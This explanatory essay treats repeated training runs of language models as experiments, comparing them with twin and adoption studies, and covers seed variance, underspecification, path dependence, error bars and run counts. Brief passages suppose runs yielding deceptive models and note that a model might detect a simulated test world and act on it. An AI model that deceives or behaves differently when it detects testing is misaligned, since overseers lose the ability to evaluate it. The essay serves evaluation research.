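# Repeated training runs as experiments on how AI models develop

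## Why a model's training can be repeated and a childhood cannot

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers write a procedure to set the weights instead of choosing them by hand. The procedure runs the network on one example after another and nudges each weight in the direction that would have made the last outputs a little better. A training run is one complete use of this procedure, from a given starting point to a final set of weights.

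Researchers can repeat a training run because it is a computation. If they change only the random choices, they get replicate runs. If they instead remove, add or alter some of the training data and keep everything else the same, this is called a data ablation. They can then compare the finished models to see which traits come out the same every time and which depend on the random choices or the altered data. People who study human development can't run this experiment, because a person grows up only once, so they have spent about a century working out substitutes.

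### One training run, from start to finish

Most of the models discussed here are language models, networks that learn to predict text. Before training begins, the program fills the network's weights with random numbers, called its initialization. The network at this point produces gibberish. The weights are random because if all the weights in a layer began equal, they would receive the same correction at every step and stay equal, and the layer could never learn more than one thing.

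Software then cuts the training text into tokens (words or pieces of words), packs the tokens into sequences of fixed length and deals the sequences out in batches. For every position in a batch the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the token that really came next. Calculus yields the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and the program moves the weights the opposite way:

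$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ for the batch at that step, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Real training software adds refinements, but the formula already includes two sources of randomness, the initialization $\theta_0$ and the sequence of batches $B_0, B_1, B_2, \ldots$, which the data order determines. Each update starts from the weights produced by the previous ones, so a chance difference at the beginning could in principle still affect the final model.

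*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes training runs of the Pythia models, a family of small and mid-sized language models with open data and weights. Each run takes 143,000 steps, and each step uses a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about two million tokens. The program saves 154 checkpoints per run, each a complete copy of the weights at that moment: one before the first update, ten at doubling intervals up to step 512, and then one every thousand steps. Years later, a researcher can load any checkpoint and give it a test that nobody had thought of at the time, whereas a psychologist cannot go back and retest someone as a four-year-old.

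A computer produces the random choices with a fixed formula that starts from a single number, the seed, so the same seed gives the same series of choices. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a page of documentation for a widely used training library, identical seeds still do not guarantee identical results across different hardware or software versions. In most experiments, a new seed changes both the initialization and the data order. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), for instance, defines its additional seeds this way. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the two separately in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, comparing models that share an initialization but not a data order, and vice versa.

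"Data order" is a slightly loose term. The software used to train the Pythia models shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences, so a new seed also changes which pieces of text end up next to each other, and van der Wal and colleagues prefer the term "batch composition". The training recipe is everything that defines a run apart from the seed: the architecture (the network's layout), the data, the objective and settings such as the learning rate.

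Predicting raw text is only the first stage of training a modern assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a model with 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, covered about 5.5 trillion tokens from sources such as web pages, academic papers and code. The team then trained the model on 100 billion tokens of selected material heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, followed by another 100 billion that included many long documents. The result was a base model, which continues text but does not reliably act as an assistant.

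Post-training turns a pretrained model into the finished model. For Olmo 3 it had three parts: fine-tuning on example responses, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a checker scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. All of the training took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, with about 47 days for pretraining and its two follow-up stages and 9 for post-training.

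Those 56 days included several runs. The team split the second stage into two parallel runs and merged the resulting weights. In post-training, it tried several learning rates and carried the best candidates forward. Anyone who proposes to repeat the training of such a model therefore has to say which stages they mean and whether they would also repeat the selection.

A training run produces a file of numbers, and researchers learn the resulting model's traits only by testing it. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, trained small models on several text collections of about 29 million words each, including transcripts of talk with children and Wikipedia articles. They held back 15 percent of each collection from training. This held-back text is in-distribution for a model trained on the rest of the same collection, because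 it comes from the same source. They also gave the models a grammar test made of paired sentences that differ in one grammatical point. For a model trained only on Wikipedia, short sentences in the style of speech to children are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ systematically from its training data. Two models with equal scores on the held-back text can have different scores on the grammar test.

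### What students of human development have instead

Identical twins are the nearest thing to a second run. They begin with the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes on which people differ. The classical twin design, which *Conventional twin studies overestimate the environmental differences between families* sets out, compares how closely the two kinds of twin resemble each other when both grow up at home. Let $A$, $C$ and $E$ be the shares of the variation in a trait that come from genes, from the environment twins share, and from everything that makes twins in one home differ. Then the correlation between identical twins is $r_{MZ} = A + C$, the correlation between fraternal twins is $r_{DZ} = \tfrac{1}{2}A + C$, and so

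$$A = 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ}), \qquad E = 1 - r_{MZ}.$$

With hypothetical correlations of 0.8 for identical twins and 0.5 for fraternal twins, genes would account for 60 percent of the variation, the shared environment for 20 percent and other factors for the remaining 20 percent. This calculation assumes that parents treat identical twins no more similarly than fraternal twins. If they dress, praise and school identical twins more similarly, the extra resemblance this produces will inflate the estimate for genes.

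One would look for the human counterpart of a seed in the remainder $E$, but $E$ combines several sources of variation. *Developmental Language Disorder and Psychopathology* lists peer relationships, random biological noise during development and measurement error among them. Two twins per genome are too few to separate these sources.

Researchers can also use identical twins to study one experience at a time. In *Does Learning to Read Improve Intelligence?*, Ritchie, Bates and Plomin (2014) followed 1,890 identical pairs from age 7, with 1,258 pairs still providing data at 16. They subtracted one twin's score from the other's, which cancels the effects of whatever the two share, including genes and family background. The twin who read better early on tended to score higher on later intelligence tests, even after accounting for the earlier gap in intelligence. Reading differences at 12 accounted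 for about 7 percent of the variation in intelligence differences at 16, or around 13 percent after correcting for measurement error.

But nobody had assigned reading skill at random. Ritchie and colleagues grant that a parent or teacher might have improved one twin's reading first and the same twin's intelligence later, without the reading itself affecting intelligence. Twins also differ somewhat from other children. *Twins and their singleton siblings differ in language, cognition, and social-emotional development* (Wood, Brown and von Stumm, 2026) compared twins with their younger siblings in 851 families. The twins generally did worse between the ages of 2 and 7, although by 7 they had pulled ahead in language.

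An adoption study can compare biological siblings who grew up in different households. Liao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations*, used Swedish registers to find 4,254 full siblings from families in which at least one parent had a psychiatric diagnosis, a suicide or suicide attempt, or a criminal record. In each family, at least one child had gone to live with adoptive parents before the age of ten and at least one had stayed. Later, 26.1 percent of the adopted siblings had a criminal conviction, compared with 34.0 percent of those who stayed. University attendance was 26.0 percent among the adopted siblings and 15.2 percent among those who stayed.

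Comparing siblings removes much of the usual confounding, since they have the same two biological parents. However, they do not have the same genes, and something determined which child was adopted. Liao and colleagues partly checked whether this selection affected the results by looking only at mothers under 21 whose firstborn was adopted, where outside circumstances probably forced the decision, and found much the same pattern. Even with this check, the study cannot show which part of the new home helped, because the adoptive parents had better education, less unemployment and fewer convictions.

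*Early-Life Nutritional Programming of Type 2 Diabetes* gives the usual definition of a natural experiment as circumstances that expose some people more than others to a suspected cause, in a way that resembles random assignment. Famines are a common example. The English and Romanian Adoptees study used another, following children whom British families adopted from severely neglectful Romanian institutions after the government there fell in 1989. The length of a child's stay depended largely on the timing of political events and little on the child, so researchers could compare short stays with long ones and attribute much of the difference to the institution. But the children experienced hunger, lack of stimulation and the absence of a steady caregiver together, so the study cannot separate their effects. The findings also may not apply to children maltreated at home, since *Childhood maltreatment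 and mental health problems* points out that such maltreatment may differ in kind from neglect in an institution.

Experimenters can control the conditions in which animals grow up. In the early 1960s the neurophysiologists Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel sewed shut one eyelid of young kittens, and some months later found hardly any cells in the visual cortex that still responded to that eye. Closing an adult cat's eye for a similar period had no such effect, which suggested a sensitive period early in life. Breeders can supply almost genetically identical mice, which experimenters can assign to cages or foster mothers at random. Scientists call this kind of work controlled rearing, and Feng and colleagues use the same phrase for training language models on altered text.

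Nobody may do this to children. Randomised trials in childhood offer something that the investigators expect to help. In the Perry Preschool Project of the 1960s, which Liao and colleagues cite among their forerunners, a randomly chosen group of the 123 disadvantaged American children received two years of extra teaching and home visits. Such a trial measures the average difference between two groups of different children, but it cannot show what any one child would have become in the other group.

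Studying the effects of a childhood can also take decades. The Swedish siblings were born between 1950 and 1980, and the registers followed them to the end of 2020. By contrast, Willison's *nanochat* describes a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that takes about four hours to train a small model that can hold a simple conversation, at a cost of about $100. A researcher who dislikes the result can change one line of code and train another model the same day.

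### Four premises

Repeated training runs are attractive because a researcher can start the same individual over, change one thing, see what becomes of it, and learn from that how AI models in general acquire their traits. This claim rests on four premises, and the evidence from replicate runs and data ablations tests each of them.

1. The starting conditions can be restored. This asks for more than the same recipe. The second run needs the same initial weights and, unless the order is what the experiment varies, the same data in the same order, on machinery that does the same arithmetic.
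2. One factor can be changed alone. Adoption swaps an entire household at once. Taking a set of documents out of the training data looks much cleaner, but it also leaves the model with less text, or with other text in the gap, and it can shift the batches in which all the remaining documents appear.
3. The resulting trait can be measured. Twin researchers have to live with test error that looks just like a real difference between twins. A grammar score is fairly easy to pin down in a model. A tendency to deceive, which may show itself only in certain situations, is another matter.
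4. The result holds for the model one cares about. Repetition is cheapest where models are small: the largest that van der Wal and colleagues trained again with new seeds has 410 million weights, against 32 billion for the larger Olmo 3. Inference from the small model to the large one is a step of its own, much like the step from twins to other children.

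## What repeated runs can and cannot establish

Testing a finished model tells a researcher about that one model, but the researcher usually wants to know about the recipe used to train it. The question might be whether more code in the training data improves reasoning, or whether a certain kind of reinforcement learning makes models deceptive. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) calls the trained model an artifact and the recipe a procedure. It studies BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Thousands of papers had reported on BERT's behaviour, but most published results rested on a few released checkpoints, so it was hard to tell which findings came from BERT's design and which from chance in a single training run.

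A recipe defines a probability distribution over models, and each new seed draws one model from it. If $L(s)$ is the score of the model that seed $s$ produces, the recipe's typical score is the average over all possible seeds, $\theta = \mathbb{E}[L(S)]$. A researcher estimates it by averaging the scores of the available runs. The spread of scores also matters, as does any small share of runs whose results differ greatly from the rest.

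A single training run is one sample of a recipe's possible outcomes. It can show that the recipe is able to produce a trait, but not how often it does.

No finite amount of testing can show that two training runs produced equivalent models, though it can show that the models differ. Glukhov (2026) points out in *Position: Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property* that two models can agree on every input anyone has tried and still differ on the next one.

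### One test score, many models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training recipe underspecified if it could return many different models that all do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Training and testing then give no reason to prefer one of these models, so something arbitrary, such as the seed, determines which one the recipe produces.

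Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. In a standard model of contagion, $\beta$ is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and $D$ is the number of days they stay infectious. Infections first grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, and only that difference can be estimated from early case counts. A disease with $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 5$ and one with $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 10$ both start out growing at 0.3 per day, but at the peak about 23 percent of the population is ill with the first and about 40 percent with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the starting value they chose for $D$, and some of the forecast peaks were orders of magnitude apart.

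Neural networks behave in much the same way. The team trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies scored 75.9 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated ones. The team found similar divergence in models for analyzing retinal scans and hospital records, and in BERT models that perform alike on the test set but differently elsewhere.

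A model can also fail out of distribution for reasons unrelated to seeds. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any model that scored as well as possible had to use it. Replicate runs of such a recipe would all share the defect, so agreement between runs is evidence that the recipe determines a trait, but not that the trait is a good one.

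Agreement between seeds also does not show that a trait would survive other small changes. The choice of optimizer, the scheme for drawing the initial weights and the batch size may each favour different models from the large set that score equally well, so D'Amour and colleagues regard their seed experiments as an underestimate of how much these models can vary. But having many such models also means a developer can add a requirement and lose little or nothing on the original test. In a preliminary experiment, the team withheld the time of day from a model that predicts kidney injury, and it predicted just as well on data from the same distribution as its training data.

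### Path dependence

A recipe can be underspecified, meaning that many different models would pass the test, and still produce the same model every time if something in the training process always favours it. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) examines whether this happens. Hebbar and Hubinger define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training, and they are mostly agnostic about how much of it there is.

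At the high extreme, the circuits a network learns early (parts of the network that each carry out a particular computation) vary from run to run and persist. Suppose early circuit A helps the network learn C, B helps it learn D, and C and D exclude each other. The final model's behavior then depends on whether A or B forms first. At the low extreme, the order in which circuits form makes no difference, or a more powerful circuit E appears late in training and eliminates both C and D. If E appears, a safety property that depended on C would look stable for most of the run and vanish near the end.

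Developers need different ways to predict a model's behaviour at the two extremes of path dependence. When path dependence is high, a developer can inspect the half-trained model and expect its broad character to last, and an early intervention can have a large effect. But another run of the same training procedure is a poor guide, and two laboratories that follow nearly the same procedure may get models with different goals. When path dependence is low, a previous run predicts the next one well, but inspecting the model halfway through training may be worthless.

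This suggests measuring both how well the middle of a run predicts its end and how well one run predicts another. Putting path dependence on a single scale assumes that when one kind of prediction works, the other fails. Hebbar and Hubinger say they don't know whether that is true. One can easily imagine a training recipe for which both work, or neither does.

Another question is whether runs that differ are spread along a continuum or fall into a few distinct clusters. This matters for the statistics because the average of clustered runs may not describe any of them, as when nine runs in ten produce an honest model and the tenth produces a deceptive one.

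Readers of the post disagreed about how path-dependent training is likely to be. One was willing to bet on essentially no path dependence in most current architectures, because results replicate so well. Another thought it would vary by training process and noted that different seeds often give quite different results in reinforcement learning. A third gave a reason to expect more path dependence in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Pretraining text is fixed in advance, so a quirk of the half-trained model has no effect on its later training data, whereas in reinforcement learning the model's behaviour affects that data and an early accident can reinforce itself. This argument is plausible, but only repeated reinforcement learning runs can test it.

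### Where the variation comes from

Suppose a laboratory measures how often its finished assistants deceive a user in a set of test scenarios. The score of one assistant is a sum of several parts:

$$Y = \mu + R + P + Q + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $R$ the effect of the recipe, $P$ the luck of the pretraining run, $Q$ the luck of the post-training run and $\varepsilon$ the measurement noise. If the parts vary independently, their variances add up:

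$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sigma_R^2 + \sigma_P^2 + \sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

To measure the effect of a change in data, researchers need to separate $R$ from the other three terms. To separate $P$ from $Q$, they have to branch the runs by pretraining several models and then post-training each of them several times. D'Amour and colleagues did this with five pretrained models, fine-tuning each one twenty times. If the twenty scores from one pretrained model are close to each other but far from the scores of another, the difference comes from pretraining.

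For a single recipe, with $a$ pretraining runs, $b$ post-training runs from each and $m$ independent measurements of each finished model, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{a} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{ab} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{abm}.$$

Only more pretraining runs can shrink the pretraining term. If the standard deviations were 3 points for pretraining, 2 for post-training and 2 for measurement, the average over twenty assistants made from one pretrained model would have a standard error of 3.1 points. With four assistants from each of five pretrained models, the standard error would be 1.5 points. Many published experiments use the first design, fine-tuning one downloaded model with many seeds, which is fine if they draw conclusions only about fine-tuning that model.

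Measurement noise has parts of its own. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from a model giving different answers to the same question from the noise of having drawn these test questions and not others. With $A(x, \epsilon)$ as the score on question $x$ and $\epsilon$ as the randomness of the answer,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big].$$

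Asking each question many times averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the error that comes from which questions were chosen. If every model takes the same test, they all share that error, and further training runs do not average it out either. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds prompt wording as a source of noise, which researchers can reduce by averaging over several wordings. But if an experimenter always scores answers the same way, adding questions does not reduce the bias from the scoring method, and the experimenter has to try another method to find out how much it matters.

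### Error bars over questions and over runs

Most published error bars account only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. If a model answers a fraction $p$ of $N$ questions correctly, the usual standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows. Because all $N$ answers come from the same model, a million questions would determine its score almost perfectly without helping to estimate $\sigma_P$ or $\sigma_Q$, just as measuring one child's height a thousand times doesn't show how much siblings differ in height.

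*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) describes an attempt to fine-tune language models to reason in Greek. When accuracy would not improve, the researchers blamed the training data for several weeks and built five more datasets. Then they retrained one configuration of a model with 36 billion weights, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent on a test of 1,000 questions. The conventional error bar for a test of that size was 3.4 points either way, but the runs differed by up to 7.7 points. That gap was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had been interpreting, so they withdrew five conclusions.

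The standard deviation across these three runs was 4.4 points, but with so few runs its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7. Two of the scores are nearly the same and the third is far lower, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos think an occasional failure is more likely than an even scatter, though three runs are too few to tell. An occasional failure would be an example of the clusters that Hebbar and Hubinger describe.

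Other traits varied little across the same three models. All of them reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the share of answers that ignored the requested format ranged from 3 to 41 percent. Researchers therefore have to estimate run-to-run variance separately for each trait, and calling a recipe "stable" makes little sense without saying which trait is meant.

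The opposite mistake is to account for variation between runs but ignore variation from the choice of test questions. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, a different set of 100 questions could easily have reversed their ranking.

Sellam and colleagues developed a method called the Multi-Bootstrap to account for variation in both seeds and test items. It draws a new set of runs from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, does the same with the test items, and recomputes the result. The spread of results over a thousand repetitions shows the joint uncertainty. They used the method to compare two ways of reducing gender stereotypes with text in which a program had swapped the pronouns. One was to train on this text from the start, and the other was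 to add it at the end of ordinary pretraining. Training from the start looked better. The p-value (roughly, the chance of seeing an advantage this large if there were no real one) was 0.005 when they accounted only for variation between seeds and 0.053 when they accounted only for variation between the 60 occupations in the test. It was 0.132 when they accounted for both, which is weak evidence of an advantage.

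### How many runs are enough

Suppose that replicate runs differ with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 3$ points, and that a researcher wants to detect a change in the data that shifts the score by $\Delta = 3$ points. With $n$ runs per condition, each average has variance $\sigma^2/n$, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level calls a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To get past that line 80 percent of the time, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting $\Delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

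$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 = 2 \times 2.8^2 \approx 16.$$

That is 16 runs with the original data and 16 with the altered data. (Estimating $\sigma$ from the same runs raises this to 17 per condition.) Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many runs, 63 per condition. With three runs per condition, a common choice, the smallest effect the experiment would detect 80 percent of the time is about 7 points. With one run per condition and no real effect, the two scores would still differ by at least 3 points nearly half the time.

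Kirouane and Petrocheilos made the same calculation for their own effects, aiming for 90 percent power. They would have needed about 11 runs per condition to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, but they did not have the resources for either.

Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. When the change is made to an already pretrained model, each model can serve as its own control, as when Ritchie and colleagues subtracted one twin's score from the other's. If the scores with and without the change have a correlation of $\rho$ across runs, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs. Sellam and colleagues took 25 pretrained BERT models and trained each a little further on the pronoun-swapped text. The models' initial stereotype scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, where 0 means no stereotyping,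 so the scores before and after overlapped. But when each model was compared with itself, the score fell in most cases, by 0.162 on average, with a p-value of 0.001.

When models are pretrained from scratch on altered data, runs can be paired only by seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* uses three seeds to compare models with 3 billion weights, with and without an extra training stage at the start. In each category of practical task, the effect of the extra stage had the same sign under all three seeds. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a team with only one seed could have reported either a loss or a gain.

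Averages are the wrong tool for a rare and serious failure. There the natural question is what a clean record proves. If each run has a probability $p$ of producing a model with the failure, and the runs are independent, then all $n$ runs come out clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

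$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The bound is 95 percent after one clean run, 63 percent after 3, and 26 percent after 10, and it takes about 300 clean runs to bring it down to 1 percent. A laboratory that has trained one model and found nothing wrong with it has therefore ruled out almost nothing about the recipe through repetition alone. It may have other grounds for confidence, such as experience with smaller models, but it needs to justify those separately.

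In this formula, $n$ is the number of runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found no Greek in 1,000 pieces of reasoning from the original model, before their fine-tuning, which puts a bound of 0.3 percent on how often that model reasons in Greek. The bound doesn't extend to what another training run would have produced. The formula also assumes that the test catches every failure. If the test catches only half, 300 clean runs support a bound of 2 percent.

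### Testing the process in simulated worlds

Replicate runs vary the seed and keep everything else fixed. In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes varying the whole world in which training takes place. He defines an alignment process as the code that people write to train a model and make it safe, and he compares this code to DNA. The model's weights are a product of the code and the world it runs in, and he suggests evaluating the code.

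To do so, researchers would build many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated actors. One might be set on Mars. The process runs from the beginning in each environment and produces a model, and the simulation then continues with that model in it. Each environment also includes a small program that checks whether things went wrong. It could compare the simulated world with and without the AI, or check whether a malicious actor used the AI to kill everyone. Experimenters can let a catastrophe run its course in a simulation, which they can't do in reality. Kalai sees this as a way to give a principle like "don't let the AI take control" a testable meaning.

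The guarantee is calculated in the same way as for a series of runs with no failures. Suppose $n$ environments are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the process would fail in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that distribution. The chance that it passes in all $n$ is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If it passes in all of 300 environments, we can be 95 percent confident that it would fail in at most about 1 percent of future draws from the same distribution.

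Kalai raises the main objection himself. People care about the real world, which nobody drew from a distribution that researchers had written down. The guarantee carries over only if reality is a plausible draw from the distribution of simulated environments. Adding environments tightens the bound for that distribution but doesn't show whether reality belongs to it. The simulated worlds also differ systematically from the real one in at least one way, which is that they are simulated, and a capable model might notice this and act on it.

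Kalai defends the method by comparing it with testing one finished model in one careful simulation. If that simulation is wrong, the test guarantees nothing, whereas a broad range of imperfect worlds may still expose some problems. Similarly, testing a drug on many people, or even on animals, gives some idea of what it will do to the next patient. This seems right, but it supports using the method to find bad processes much more than using it to certify good ones. Kalai also concedes that the simulators may be too strict or too simple, and that the procedure is expensive because each environment needs its own training run.

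A related scheme avoids most of that work by testing one fixed model, with no retraining. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes what people want from a model as a distribution over specific requirements, each with its own test cases and threshold for acceptable performance. The method checks whether a model that meets the requirements used in training also meets newly drawn ones. By the paper's simplest theorem, about 3,500 new requirements with ten test cases each, plus a similar number of fresh cases for the old requirements, are enough to estimate the gap between old and new to within 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with 95 percent confidence. But the result applies only to the model tested, and it has the same weakness as Kalai's, because the requirements have to represent what people really want.

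Evaluating a process also requires a way to tell whether two runs belong to the same process. Glukhov argues that anyone who oversees the training procedure still has to state which deviations from it make it a different process. If a laboratory tested its code in 300 small simulated worlds and then ran it on real text with a thousand times the computing power, it would have to explain why both count as the same process.

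## Language models pretrained several times on the same data

For years hardly anyone repeated the pretraining of a language model just to see what would change, because pretraining is the expensive stage and researchers could download finished weights instead. In 2021, Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT 25 times. BERT learns by filling in words blanked out of a text, and they used the standard version, which has about 110 million weights. Each run took two million steps, or about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. The runs used different seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the order of the data.

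They then fine-tuned all 25 models on common tests of language understanding and compared them with Google's original BERT. On most tests the original scored within the range of the new models, but it beat all 25 at judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and it did worse than they did at answering questions about a passage. Chance may not fully explain these differences, because the original is not an exact replicate of the new models. Its exact training data was not available, so the team used a later collection made in the same way, and they also changed a few settings.

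The contrast is sharpest in the pronoun test that Sellam and colleagues used to try out their remedies for gender stereotypes, in which a model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed within about 1.2 points of 62.6 percent across pretraining seeds, but the stereotype score, which measures how closely a model's gender preferences track the real gender make-up of 60 occupations, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. To find the source of this variation, the team trained five pronoun classifiers on top of each pretrained model. Differences between the classifiers accounted for some of it, but a large part came from the pretraining seed.

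### Fifty runs of the small Pythia models

The BERT runs cover only one size of an older kind of model. Van der Wal and colleagues used the Pythia family, whose models predict the next token as current ones do. They trained models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights). With the existing run at each size, that makes 50 runs, all on the same 300 billion tokens of English text.

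Most measurements were similar across runs. At each size, the runs ended with similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and their scores all began to climb around step 1,000. The team also trained probes, small classifiers that predict facts such as a word's part of speech from the model's internal activity. The probes improved on nearly the same schedule in every run. Their progress in small models also correlated closely with their progress in larger ones, at between 0.94 and 0.99.

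Similar accuracy does not mean similar answers, however. To compare individual answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed rate of agreement $p_o$ for the rate $p_e$ that luck alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Agreement between seeds, measured by kappa, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to near 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there for the rest of training. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, a kappa of 0.5 means they pick the same option on 62.5 percent of the questions. So two runs can get the same share of questions right and still choose different answers on more than a third of them. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that agreement peaked early because all the models initially gave the same wrong answers.

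Scores on tests of gender bias also varied a lot between seeds here, but the team attributes this more to the tests, some of which are short or contain poor items, than to real differences between the models. The same doubt applies to part of the BERT result. Training five classifiers per model shows that the pretraining seed matters for those 60 occupations, but the models might rank differently on another 60.

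Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights, went wrong. They were the only runs whose final accuracy on any of four tests was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. In both runs, the training loss spiked and accuracy dropped sharply partway through training.

Van der Wal and colleagues also found signs of the problem in the weights. They described each checkpoint by a set of statistics, such as the overall size of the weights and how much they vary, and fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorted the checkpoints into five states. A normal run passes through the states one after another. The two outliers entered the third state too early, never made the usual move to the fourth, and later returned to a state they had already left. During this departure from the normal path, the singular values of their weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix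 stretches its input in different directions, first spread out and then abruptly bunched together. Accuracy fell at the same time.

The weights left the normal path long before the test scores fell, but this doesn't yet provide a practical early warning. The team could predict a run's final accuracy reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, which is too late to save much. The prediction is also easy to overrate, because it uses counts of five states to explain the scores of only ten runs.

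Two of the ten runs at the larger size failed, but with so few runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3 to 56 percent. It is also unclear whether the larger size contributed to the failures. If two failures were distributed at random among the 50 runs, both would occur at the same size about 18 percent of the time.

### Comparing whole predictions

Kappa registers only which option a model picks. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compare all the probabilities that two models assign. Let $c$ be a context, meaning the text so far, and let $p_\theta(s \mid c)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token $s$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between this model and one from another seed, $\theta'$, is

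$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta'}) = \sum_{s} p_\theta(s \mid c)\,\log \frac{p_\theta(s \mid c)}{p_{\theta'}(s \mid c)}.$$

It is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as they part. Averaged over pairs of seeds and over many contexts, it yields a single number for how far apart the runs of a recipe are. (Fehlauer and colleagues put a minus sign in front and call the result convergence.)

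Earlier work compared the models by correlating their predictions, but correlation can understate or overstate how similar they are. Two untrained models make nearly identical predictions because both give every token almost the same tiny probability, yet their correlation is close to zero because the remaining differences are noise. If two models rank words the same way but one is more confident, the correlation can be close to one even though the probabilities differ a great deal.

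The team applied the measure to five seeds of each Pythia size on 4,662 tokens of held-out text, at checkpoints spaced mostly at doubling intervals. The runs converged and diverged in four phases.

Almost nothing happens until about step 16. The initialization makes every model's output close to uniform, and the learning rate is still very small. Between steps 16 and 256, the models rapidly become more alike because they all learn how frequent each token is and predict from that alone, ignoring context. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they diverge just as sharply as each begins to use the context in its own way. After that, they slowly become more alike again.

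In the third phase, the loss keeps falling, so the models get closer to the true distribution of text even as they get further from each other. This can happen because the models agreed at step 256 by all making the same mistake. Suppose that two words are equally likely to come next in some context, and that two models which go by overall frequency both give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence between the models is zero, and the divergence of the truth from each is 0.51. If one model later gives 0.7 and 0.3 and the other gives 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence of the truth from each falls to 0.09, but the divergence between the models rises to 0.34.

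Fehlauer and colleagues note that the slow return begins just as induction heads form, and suggest that these heads may stabilise training. Induction heads are parts of the network that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but also with an effect of the learning rate. According to van der Wal and colleagues, the learning rate finishes its initial climb at about step 2,000 and then declines. Fehlauer and colleagues list the learning-rate schedule as a possible source of artifacts. Separating the two explanations would require training models with a different schedule.

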